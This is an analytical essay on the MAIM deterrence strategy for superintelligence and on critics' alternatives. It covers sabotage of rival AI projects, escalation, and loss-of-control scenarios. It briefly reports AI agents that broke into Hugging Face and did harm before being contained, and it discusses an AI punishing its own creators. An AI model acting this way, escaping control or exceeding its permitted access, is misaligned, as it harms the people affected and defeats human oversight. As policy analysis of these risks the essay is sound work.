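Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that political and military questions require very different information, so analysts should be wary of using combat games to study deterrence or escalation control. A realistic simulation of missile strikes on datacenters may therefore be little help in predicting whether leaders would order them.

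Mathematical models avoid some of these problems, but their results still depend on their assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* adds three features to a simple model of the race: sudden breakthroughs in weapons, repeated interactions between rivals, and preemptive strikes. Each makes the race less stable. The result for repeated interactions is surprising because rivals can often cooperate more easily when each can punish the other later.

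RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes one way to lose that advantage. As states come to believe AGI is close, they have less time to punish a rival that breaks an agreement. The same reasoning applies to failed sabotage. An attacker that failed early could try something else or negotiate. An attacker that failed near the end of the race would have less time to do either, and its target would have less reason to fear another attempt. In both models, a shared fear of catastrophe could also encourage restraint.

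Experts disagree about how dangerous such a failure would be. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rate the risk of war as high if states threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They also rate it as high if the United States races for global dominance, and as lower if governments largely leave AI companies alone. These ratings are their own judgments, and the paper lists whether sabotage would cause further escalation as an open research question.

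In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, in which states could misjudge each other. Miles Brundage is more concerned that competition will push companies and governments to move too fast and neglect safety. A failed attack could worsen both problems by giving the target reasons to hide its work and finish it sooner.

James Fearon, another contributor, thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or defend perfectly against them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state whose sabotage had failed could stop escalating without leaving itself open to conquest. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger similarly warns that fears about AGI could make countries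 behave unpredictably. A leader who expected nuclear weapons to stop protecting their country might order a missile strike even if Fearon is right.

Mueller advises states to resist "clandestine preventive gambits" against a serious adversary unless they are confident the attack is worthwhile and are ready for exposure or escalation. A government that followed this advice would have to decide, before ordering the first attack, what it would do if sabotage failed.

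## What does the plan say if deterrence collapses?

Deterrence collapses when rivals can no longer stop a state's bid for an AI monopoly, or when their attempts to stop it turn into a war. One failed attack is not enough, because the attacker may try again and the racing state may still back down. Superintelligence Strategy has no chapter on collapse. Several of its recommendations would matter if collapse happened, but they are scattered through the paper, which gives other reasons for most of them.

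### What the paper provides

The plan's most direct provision for a collapse of deterrence is the top rung of its escalation ladder, broader hostilities. These include large-scale attacks on many datacenters and threats to a rival's other assets, which a government could try if attacks on a single project had failed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no further steps and do not explain how the two sides would de-escalate.

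Remote datacenters and a known escalation ladder would limit the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope AI-assisted inspections would help keep a conflict "confined to the disabling of AI development programs". Inspectors might do this by identifying which of a rival's datacenters were harmless, so that an attacker had no reason to hit them.

The advice on competitiveness in Superintelligence Strategy would help a state that had to live with a stronger or hostile rival. Domestic chip factories would let the United States keep building AI hardware if a war cut off Taiwan, and AI-enabled weapons would strengthen its armed forces. Nonproliferation could give a society time to become more resilient, for example by repairing vulnerable software before terrorists gained the means to attack it. Superintelligence Strategy calls an intelligence recursion "currently ill-advised" and recommends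 several layers of safeguards for one.

### How a superintelligence project could end

"Superintelligence Strategy" comes closest to describing what happens if deterrence fails in a branching diagram of what might follow if the United States began a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The branches depend on whether China sabotages the project, which country gets ahead if it doesn't, whether the leading country keeps control of its recursion, and whether that country builds a "superweapon" that could give it a strategic monopoly.

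Hendrycks and colleagues give no probabilities, so those in the last column of the table are invented. China has a 60 percent chance of sabotaging the project. If it does not, the United States has a 75 percent chance of leading. Whichever country leads has a 30 percent chance of losing control. If the United States leads and keeps control, it has a 40 percent chance of building a superweapon.

| Route through the diagram | Ending | Illustrative chance |
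|---|---|---|
| China sabotages the project | Escalation | 60% |
| The United States leads and keeps control but builds no superweapon | Escalation | 13% |
| The United States leads, keeps control and builds a superweapon | It crushes China | 8% |
| The United States leads and loses control | Omnicide (the death of everyone) | 9% |
| China leads, keeps control and builds a superweapon | It crushes the United States | 7% |
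| China leads and loses control | Omnicide | 3% |

With these numbers, 73 percent of projects end in escalation, which is consistent with the claim in Superintelligence Strategy that extreme escalation is the typical outcome. But most of those escalations come from Chinese sabotage, the same act that MAIM relies on to defeat a bid for monopoly. The diagram ends there and does not show whether the American project recovers, Washington retaliates or the two governments negotiate.

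Hendrycks and colleagues describe one route in more detail. The United States gets ahead and keeps control of its recursion, but achieves neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. This may be the easiest of the six endings to recover from, because both countries survive and neither can dominate the other. "Superintelligence Strategy" does not discuss how the two countries would recover.

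The diagram is a good argument against starting such a project, but it is much less useful to a government whose rival has already started one.

### If a rival completes a recursion unseen

Suppose the United States learned that China had finished a recursion six weeks earlier. Whether sabotage still made sense would depend on what the recursion had produced. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it might not be explosive and might instead give China a lead lasting for years. The United States could then have time to respond, but *Superintelligence Strategy* does not say whether to attack the finished AI, try to match it or bargain.

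Superintelligence Strategy counts the theft of model weights as covert sabotage. This step on its escalation ladder would still be useful if deterrence collapsed, because a government with a working copy could catch up partway. Delaney notes that a country able to steal weights well into an intelligence explosion might never fall far behind, although China might get less from the same model because it has fewer chips. Theft could also be much harder by then, since the AI could help guard its own weights.

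The government would also need to know what its own companies could do. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagines officials in the White House Situation Room hearing from the CIA about a big new Chinese project. They ask how advanced American companies are, and nobody knows, because the government has stopped requiring the companies to report. He suggests that Congress make companies tell Washington whatever they already tell foreign governments. This would take little effort and would not need China's cooperation, but it would only help officials understand their position.

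### If a rival controls superintelligence

In the diagram, a country that controls a superweapon crushes its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses on preventing this and does not explain what the weaker country should do if prevention fails. The weaker country might still have choices for a time, because building superintelligence is not the same as defeating a nuclear power.

Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon. Armed forces can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a small part of an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state win, from an overwhelming one, which lets it win with almost no damage to itself. If the advantage were only decisive, the weaker state could still inflict severe damage on the winner.

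It could use the interval to disperse its missile submarines and mobile launchers, and to seek terms. Superintelligence Strategy gives advice on military strength that might help with dispersal, but does not present it as a way to hold out against a superintelligent rival. The paper gives no advice on the terms.

Any terms would be hard to trust. Delaney considers an American promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow China's government, and doubts that it would bind the United States once ordinary international pressure had stopped working. Washington could write the promise into the rules that govern its AI's behavior, and require the AI to block any attempt to build a successor without those rules. He thinks American leaders might be unwilling to accept such a strict limit on themselves. China would also need a way to check that the AI followed the rules.

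### If a state loses control

In the diagram, loss of control means the end of humanity, which would leave nobody to carry out a fallback plan. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion would probably end this way even with the best existing safeguards. If they are right, putting nearly all the effort into prevention is reasonable.

The diagram has no ending between a controlled recursion and extinction, but people can also lose control of AI for a while and then regain it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did harm before the company contained them. A more capable AI might spread further and still leave governments time to act.

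If deterrence collapses, the most relevant proposal in Superintelligence Strategy is the joint off-switch. It would work only while the AI depended on datacenters the switch could reach, so governments would also have to look for copies elsewhere. An inventory of chips would help them search.

If a country lost control of an AI it had built, its government might ask a rival to help sabotage the datacenter. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss such a request, but governments would need to agree on a procedure for it beforehand. Otherwise, a military commander who saw a foreign attack on the power grid might retaliate before learning that someone in their own government had asked for it.

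Superintelligence Strategy also describes a gradual loss of control, in which society hands more and more decisions to automated systems until it cannot manage without them. Sabotage would achieve little against this, because no single datacenter would be responsible and shutting them all down would stop services that people rely on.

### If a war over datacenters begins

The measures for limiting damage apply most directly if deterrence collapses. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks says he wants sabotage to be "surgical". Remote siting would work best if states gave their largest datacenters their own power plants, since an attack on a shared plant would also affect a city.

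The fighting might spread to Taiwan, since China could do lasting damage to American AI by blockading the island and cutting off its chip exports. Conversely, Delaney points out that attacks on American datacenters would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Hendrycks calls the loss of Taiwan's chips a "clear loss condition" for the United States. In March 2025 he cited forecasts of at least a 20 percent chance of a Chinese invasion this decade. Domestic factories would reduce the damage only if companies finished building them before the war, and they would also be obvious targets.

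Hendrycks and colleagues do not say on what terms such a war should end. The two sides would have to decide whether each could rebuild its datacenters, who would inspect the new ones and what should happen to any surviving models. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs a condition of the ceasefire, and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had to accept those terms because it had lost the war, but the United States and China could not expect to impose such terms on each other. If they stopped fighting without agreeing on terms, both might rebuild in secret.

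### Who decides that deterrence has failed?

Under MAIM, each government judges for itself whether deterrence has collapsed. Hendrycks and colleagues propose no test for this and name no person or organization that would declare it. Barnett and Scher set two conditions for stability, visibility and the capacity for sabotage, which could serve as a test. Once either is gone, deterrence no longer has a basis. But a state might not notice the loss, especially if its rival had moved the important work to an undiscovered site.

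Open attacks might not stop AI development either. David Abecassis of MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises on AI competition, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both sides slowed down but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he notes that the sample was limited.

Deterrence clearly failed to prevent attacks in those games, but it partly succeeded if its purpose was to gain time. A government that thought deterrence had failed might prepare for a rival's superintelligence, while one satisfied with delay might keep sabotaging and start those preparations too late.

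### Which provisions would survive?

Several measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* depend on a rival's cooperation, which could disappear in the crisis that made them necessary. The last column of the table is an assessment of how well each measure would hold up.

| Provision | When a state would need it | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted inspections | A rival may be hiding a recursion | Probably not, because the rival can keep inspectors out |
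| Cyberattacks | A rival has superintelligence | Doubtful, because the AI could find and repair software flaws |
| Joint off-switch | A state loses control of its AI | Only if it reaches every datacenter the AI is using |
| Known escalation ladder | A war over datacenters begins | Partly, because at least one side has already misjudged the other |
| Remote datacenters | Missile strikes begin | Yes, because the buildings are still far from cities |
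| Domestic chip factories | A war cuts off Taiwan | Yes, unless the enemy destroys them |
| Limits on hardening | A rival secretly protects its project | No, and they leave the state that obeyed them exposed |

The limits on hardening datacenters could do the most harm. Suppose the United States and China both agreed to leave their datacenters vulnerable, and China then secretly built a protected one. The United States might be unable to stop the Chinese project, while China could still sabotage any American attempt to catch up. Burying its own datacenters for protection would take the United States years.

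A clause letting either side withdraw would not help much. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, which was reasonable when missile defenses took years to build. During a recursion at ten times the ordinary pace, a rival could make five years of progress in those six months.

### The intended way out

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. In their conclusion, states grow richer by using AI in their economies and have more to gain from trading with one another, which encourages them to ease tensions. They could then pursue a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. The plan still ends with superintelligence, but no state would control it alone.

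Hendrycks and his co-authors have described this exit in different ways. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks says that states might accept superintelligence under "more agreeable conditions", such as clear benefit sharing, but "much later on". Hendrycks and Khoja aim for a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. This would be a safer standoff and might lead to the joint project, but they do not describe what would come after it. A diagram in "Superintelligence Strategy" labels MAIM stable and mutual disarmament unstable, and includes neither détente nor a joint project.

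A longer wait for détente is riskier because the standoff can break down at any time. If the chance of collapse were 5 percent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 14 percent over three years, 40 percent over ten and 64 percent over twenty. The yearly chance might also rise as hardware and algorithms improved, which is why *Against racing to AGI* expects a deterrence regime to be temporary. Détente would have to arrive before deterrence collapsed, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why it would.

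### The missing steps

States would first have to agree that a recursion was safe enough to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to be about as cautious as Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist. According to the paper, he would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Physicists could use what they knew about nuclear reactions to calculate the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can yet do the same for an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research autonomously. Testing could not fill the gap, because researchers would need about a million recursions without a disaster to be 95 percent confident from trials alone that the risk was below three in a million. Superintelligence Strategy warns that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages at large scale without risking catastrophe.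 The supervisors would need a much better theory of how advanced AI behaves, or they would have to accept a far higher risk. The paper does not say who would decide whether to accept it.

States would also need an organization to run the project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international consortium modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and compare it with the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They treat the consortium as a less-cited variant of the monopoly strategy and discuss it only briefly because policymakers have shown less interest in it. Yet the exit they propose would need a similar organization, with rules on where the chips would be, who could copy the weights and who could order a halt.

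The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States wanted to keep its atomic bombs until international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. A joint AI project could stall in the same way. The leading country would have to share its methods, and the others would have to stop their secret work, before either side could be sure that the other would do its part.

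Countries outside the project might object too. If the United States and China built superintelligence together, Russia could see a two-state monopoly and have the same motive for sabotage that MAIM attributes to any threatened power. Admitting more countries would reduce that danger but make agreement harder. Superintelligence Strategy calls for multilateral supervision but doesn't specify who would belong or how the members would divide the benefits.

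The members would also have to decide whether to keep their own means of sabotage. Giving them up would leave little protection against one member seizing the project, but if the members kept them, someone might tamper with a recursion that the others were trying to run as carefully as possible.

### Can deterrence lead to cooperation?

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to doubts about the exit by calling deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. The tools of MAIM would let them do both, so states that built these tools for deterrence could later use them to enforce a treaty. A reluctant state might also accept inspections under pressure and then find itself better off with them.

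The Cold War gives this argument some support. In 1972, during détente, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that limited their long-range missile launchers. Each could destroy the other at the time. But both already had satellites that could count launchers without the other side's permission, and governments have no comparable way to see what an AI chip is computing. As Abecassis argued, states may need inspections before they can make the threat that is supposed to secure those inspections. In its essay, MIRI adds that transparency measures obtained by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust them.

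The reply is about a deterrent that works, so it offers little help once deterrence has collapsed. If sabotage cannot stop a hardened project, a treaty enforced by sabotage cannot stop it either. The states would need another penalty, such as cutting off the violator's chip supply. They would therefore do better to negotiate while the threat of sabotage is still believable, but a state confident of winning has the least reason to accept limits at that point.

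### Should a strategy paper contain a war plan?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a strategy, not a war plan. Armed forces prepare war plans in secret, using information about targets and weapons that a public paper could not contain. Publishing a detailed plan for the collapse of deterrence might also help a rival prepare for the response. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM also prepare war plans for various scenarios, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's AI development.

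This defense applies better to the choice of targets than to the aims of a war, because governments could discuss how they would judge that deterrence had failed, or what settlement they would accept, without revealing military secrets. Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues that he wanted "at least something lying around" when rapid progress in AI made people ask what to do. But if leaders first turn to the paper in a crisis, deterrence may already be failing.

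They would then have to compare outcomes that the paper does not rank. Delaney sets out three: MAIM leads to a nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does not intervene and the United States races ahead alone. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and whether a future shared with China is better than one dominated by the United States. Someone who thought AI could not be made safe without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one, while someone who most feared a nuclear winter would prioritize avoiding escalation.

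## What have critics proposed instead?

Most critics who propose an alternative to MAIM agree that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. Some want rivals to respond earlier, or want states to gain more from holding back. Others would reduce the harm to a country that loses the race. The newest proposal, in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026), would rely on a future superintelligence to punish whoever cheated to build it.

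| Proposal | What it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's repairs to MAIM | The trigger | Rivals respond to chip factories or large concentrations of chips, well before a recursion |
| Threat of Sabotage, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | The trigger and the time to respond | States make their AI projects easier to watch, easier to sabotage and slower to finish |
| Resilient Equilibrium, from Mazarr | The reward for restraint and the harm done by losing | States promise not to attack each other's AI and become harder to harm |
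| Manheim's agreement | The cost of cheating | A superintelligence takes away more than the cheater gained |
| AGI Rideout, from Frelinger and Mueller | The harm done by losing | The United States protects its AI industry and prepares to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons |

### Drawing the line earlier

In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis sets seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has difficulty meeting most of them. He considers the biggest problem to be the lack of a clear red line that rivals can monitor. He proposes moving the line from AI research to the hardware it needs, such as advanced chip factories or the large concentrations of chips used to train frontier models. The last column of the table is an assessment of how much this would help.

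| Condition | Doubt about MAIM | Would a line at hardware help? |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot get what it wants without crossing the line | A laboratory can approach a recursion in small steps | Yes, as long as dangerous AI needs many advanced chips |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Outsiders struggle to follow a laboratory's progress | Yes, because factories and large datacenters are visible |
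| Rivals can say clearly where the line is | The paper does not define a destabilizing project precisely | Yes, because governments can count chips |
| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably only delay the project | Partly, because chip factories are few and slow to replace |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Open attacks could escalate | Probably not, because the danger would seem more distant |
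| The cost outweighs the possible gain | Delay is a small price for a chance at dominance | Partly, because losing a factory causes a longer delay |
| The racing state weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could lead to reckless decisions | No |

Abecassis does find one point in MAIM's favor. Leaders often avoid risks, so they might choose not to race if they would probably fail, even if racing offered the better average payoff.

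The earlier line would give rivals much more warning, but it would also prohibit more AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues would let states keep improving their AI as long as they avoided especially dangerous work, whereas Abecassis wants to forestall advanced AI altogether. He accepts that this would delay some of its benefits. In the payoff model, that delay makes restraint less attractive, so rivals would need a stronger threat to deter the same state.

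Rivals may also be less willing to enforce an early line. A government would struggle to justify attacking a chip factory over what someone might do with the chips years later. Because so many chips come from Taiwan, a Chinese threat against chip production could look like a threat to invade. Abecassis himself asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls to stop AI development, and he wants researchers to work out what would change their minds.

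Abecassis does not spell out a fallback, but the proposal has a natural one. If a state crossed a line drawn at hardware, its rivals might still have months or years to negotiate or prepare sabotage before a recursion began. But this depends on how many chips the state already has. Barnett and Scher point out that existing chips may be enough for some dangerous activities, so stopping the production of new ones might help less.

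### Making projects easier to stop

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. One of them, Threat of Sabotage, is a version of MAIM. They prefer an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt dangerous AI development. Their proposal is much broader than the MAIM paper's joint off-switch for a single project.

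| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, Threat of Sabotage carries less risk of losing control of AI than an American race for dominance does, but just as much risk of war. Barnett and Scher think states could make Threat of Sabotage more stable by changing the conditions it depends on.

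States could agree to monitor each other's datacenters and track the location of every AI chip, which would make AI projects more visible. They could ban datacenters in bunkers or submarines to keep projects vulnerable to sabotage. Barnett and Scher also ask what a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

States could also lengthen the breakout time, which here means the time a country would need to secretly exceed the permitted level of AI. They might do this by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If AIs could already automate AI research, states might have to delete them and go back to weaker models.

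Suppose a rival needs two months to detect a project, one to decide and one to prepare an attack. It would be too late to stop a project with a breakout time of three months. Inspections that cut detection to two weeks would reduce the total response time to two and a half months, barely fast enough. If the racing state also gave up three-quarters of its chips, and progress slowed in proportion, the breakout time would rise to a year. With both measures, the rival would have more than nine months to spare.

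The calculation assumes that the state gives up everything it promised to. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a datacenter, but they cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy of a deleted model. Barnett and Scher acknowledge this difficulty. They also worry that repeated sabotage might stop working as each side uses up its methods and strengthens its defenses.

These repairs would remove one of MAIM's main advantages, that it can begin without a treaty. Barnett and Scher recognize that states willing to allow inspections, scrap chips and delete models would already have agreed to much of what an Off Switch requires. They see Threat of Sabotage as a possible step toward that agreement. They would not be satisfied with even a stable version, because the United States and China could stop seeking dominance over each other and still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.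 If the regime broke down before then, states would need emergency communications and ways to de-escalate, which the agenda lists as questions for further research.

### Giving states a reason to hold back

A state that holds back gives up its chance of winning, so it may want something in return. Abecassis suggests that rivals could promise to share the benefits of AI as well as making threats, but he leaves the details to future research. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller similarly includes technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make a state prefer the status quo to an attack.

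In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that sets standards for telling military AI from civilian AI, for example by requiring watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have reason to join, since governments might pay more for members' products and nonmembers could lose access to valuable markets. The cartel could prevent some false alarms about ordinary datacenters, but it would do less about an intelligence recursion, because a company can automate its own research without building anything military.

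Mazarr wants the United States and China to make formal commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. His plan, Resilient Equilibrium, would back these promises with three other measures:

- Intelligence agencies would follow rival AI programs closely and watch for misuse and loss of control.
- The United States would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- The whole country would become more resilient, with better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure, and AI systems that an attacker could not easily find or destroy.

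This plan addresses MAIM's tendency to reward whoever attacks first. A state that knew its AI industry could survive an attack would have less reason to panic over an ambiguous warning. It could also retaliate, and Mazarr wants potential attackers to know this. He expects a gradual path, on which dangers such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on infrastructure would appear one by one. Bombing a rival's datacenters would be a poor response to most of them.

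The pledge gives each side some reassurance, but it also removes one way to stop a bid for monopoly. The threat of retaliation would deter attacks on AI projects but not the projects themselves. Mazarr relies instead on neither country being able to get far enough ahead, which could be difficult to arrange. If the United States and China each thought they needed a three-month lead to feel safe, at least one would always be trying to catch up.

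Mazarr concedes that the situation could be different if a single, profound threshold left one side facing strategic defeat. His plan would still make the threatened state's society more resilient and give it the means to retaliate, but the state could not stop the leading project without breaking its promise.

### Leaving punishment to the superintelligence

Manheim writes about agreements on AI in general rather than MAIM in particular. Any treaty would be vulnerable to cheating because a state that secretly built a superintelligence could gain so much. He therefore proposes a public agreement that cheaters should lose more than they gain. It would apply to any limits on AI development that companies and governments widely accepted, but would not set limits itself.

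The superintelligence itself would enforce the agreement. If it shared broadly held human values, it would understand that its creators had acted treacherously by breaking the agreement, and it might punish them or refuse to help them. Manheim expects people to write about the agreement so widely that developers could hardly keep it out of the AI's training data. Anyone thinking of cheating would then have to worry that their own AI might punish them.

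Some simple arithmetic shows why the punishment should exceed the gain. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of *G*, and the cheater expects with probability *q* that the AI will impose a loss of *k* times that gain. The average result of cheating is

*G* × (1 − *qk*).

If *q* is the chance of punishment and *k* is the loss divided by the gain, cheating stops being worthwhile on average once *qk* exceeds 1. If the AI only took back the gain (*k* = 1), even a small chance of escaping punishment would make cheating worthwhile. A loss of twice the gain would deter anyone who saw more than a 50 percent chance of punishment, and a loss of five times the gain would lower that threshold to 20 percent.

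Unlike MAIM, the proposal doesn't require anyone to detect the project in time. But it depends on the AI caring about the agreement, and an AI can know about a promise without caring whether anyone keeps it. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for agreements would be untrustworthy, so building it would be foolish and self-defeating. Military leaders, however, might trust such an AI precisely because it obeyed them and ignored promises to their enemies.

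The agreement also does not settle who cheated first. American and Chinese developers could each build an AI that treated the other side as having broken the rules, especially if they trained it on their own country's account of events. A government that expected its rival to cheat might still risk punishment rather than be conquered.

If the superintelligence ignores the agreement, the proposal provides no other protection. Manheim claims only that it could shift incentives at least marginally, not that it would be enough to ensure safety. But trying it takes few resources, and states could still use inspections or deterrence as well.

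### Surviving a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to keep the United States safe whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that attacks on it would be less tempting and do less damage, and would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they change. Frelinger and Mueller want American leaders to have as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI.

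This avoids one of MAIM's hardest problems, because the United States could begin preparing without knowing whether China had started a recursion. It would still need to find out which weapons China was developing, but that may be easier than working out what a datacenter is computing, since armed forces usually have to test and deploy new weapons, with the exception of cyberweapons.

A country that expected to survive coming second in the race to superintelligence would have less reason to cut corners on safety or attack the leading country. But American resilience would mainly reassure Americans, and Chinese leaders would still fear an American superintelligence unless China could withstand the transition too.

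Protecting an industry costs money that a competitor could spend on research. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives a reason to think the spending might be worthwhile. He sees the competition partly as a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A more resilient country could come out ahead even if its rival had the best models for a time.

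Rideout offers less protection against loss of control. Backup power and spare datacenters could keep useful services running during an attack, but could also make a dangerous AI harder to shut down. A state using this strategy would therefore need reliable ways to stop its own systems.

### Could projects be both vulnerable and resilient?

MAIM and its alternatives conflict most sharply over whether AI projects should be able to withstand an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep projects that could lead to superintelligence "visible and vulnerable", while Frelinger and Mueller want to prevent attacks from disrupting American technological progress.

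Outside the AI industry, the two strategies are fairly compatible. A government could protect its hospitals, power grid and nuclear forces, and develop defenses against new weapons, without making its largest AI projects or training datacenters harder to sabotage.

Within the AI industry, a state could try to protect ordinary services and leave its most dangerous work exposed. Whether this would work depends on how many chips a recursion needs. Suppose 20 percent of a country's AI chips would survive an attack. If a recursion needed 60 percent of the chips, the attack would stop it, and the surviving chips could still run essential services. If it needed only 10 percent, the surviving chips could continue it, so protecting enough chips to run the services would also protect the recursion.

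Better algorithms would make this problem worse because a recursion would need fewer chips. States could respond by letting inspectors check what protected datacenters were doing, or by using chips that could not easily run AI research. Both would depend on verification methods still under development. Without them, a state would have to choose between an AI industry that could survive a war and one that rivals could reliably stop.

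Changing from one strategy to the other would also be risky. If American companies spent several years dispersing and protecting their datacenters, China might see those years as its last chance to sabotage them. Mueller argues that China might hold back if it decided instead to follow the United States closely, steal what it could and rely on putting the technology to better use. An attack would then interrupt the research it hoped to copy.

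### If the lead is decisive

If sole control of superintelligence brought the decisive advantage that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, resilience might only postpone defeat. Delaney points out that the size of the gap between the two countries' AI would matter more than which reached superintelligence first.

A country relying on rideout would have to keep pace with the leader's inventions. If a rival fielded a new kind of weapon every two months and the United States needed six months to develop a defense against each one, a single team working on them one at a time would have countered only four of the rival's 12 weapons after two years. Three teams working in parallel could keep up, but the United States would usually still be exposed to about three weapons. The strategy would then succeed only if none of those three could win a war within six months.

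Nuclear weapons might give the weaker country that time. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon gives two reasons to doubt that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. Even a near-perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb, including smuggled devices and underwater drones. The leading country also could not rehearse a disarming attack under real conditions, so it could never be very confident of success.

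Rideout has a good chance of working if Fearon is right, and states have less reason to fight over superintelligence. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, no amount of protection for datacenters would be enough without a way to catch up. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) advises American policymakers to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology" if China gets it first. That would be a useful addition to Rideout, but the reverse engineering or theft would have to happen before the leader's advantage became too large.

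An economic lead might also last without any superweapon. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) provides a framework for distinguishing leads that fade from those that reinforce themselves. Rideout would work better against a lead that fades. A self-reinforcing lead could leave the weaker country safe from invasion but increasingly unable to pay for its defenses.

### Does restraint need a threat behind it?

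Hendrycks and Khoja's doubts about voluntary halts that nobody can enforce apply to other promises too. They argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not be enough to make Russia feel safe. On this argument, Mazarr's pledge would make the problem worse, because states would be promising not to use the force that could stop a cheater.

How governments treat their own companies supports part of this case. Abecassis notes that a government may let private firms race ahead because it fears any interference would ruin its chance of winning. A RAND mathematical model of the race also suggests that incentives will keep favoring speed. Both points suggest that general appeals for caution would have little effect, though neither shows that sabotage would solve the problem.

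Most of the critics want more than promises, however. Abecassis would keep the threat of attack but move its trigger earlier, and Mazarr would keep the means to retaliate. The disagreement is mainly about what should provoke a response. Under MAIM, a state may attack a project because of what it could become, while under Mazarr's plan it would respond after an attack. His rule is easier to apply, but the response would come too late if the first attack were decisive.

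States could combine the two approaches by promising not to attack any project that accepted inspections. This would make Mazarr's pledge conditional and give developers a reason to be open, while keeping the threat that Hendrycks and Khoja consider essential. It would work only if inspections could reveal a recursion and states did not treat every refusal as proof of a bid for monopoly.
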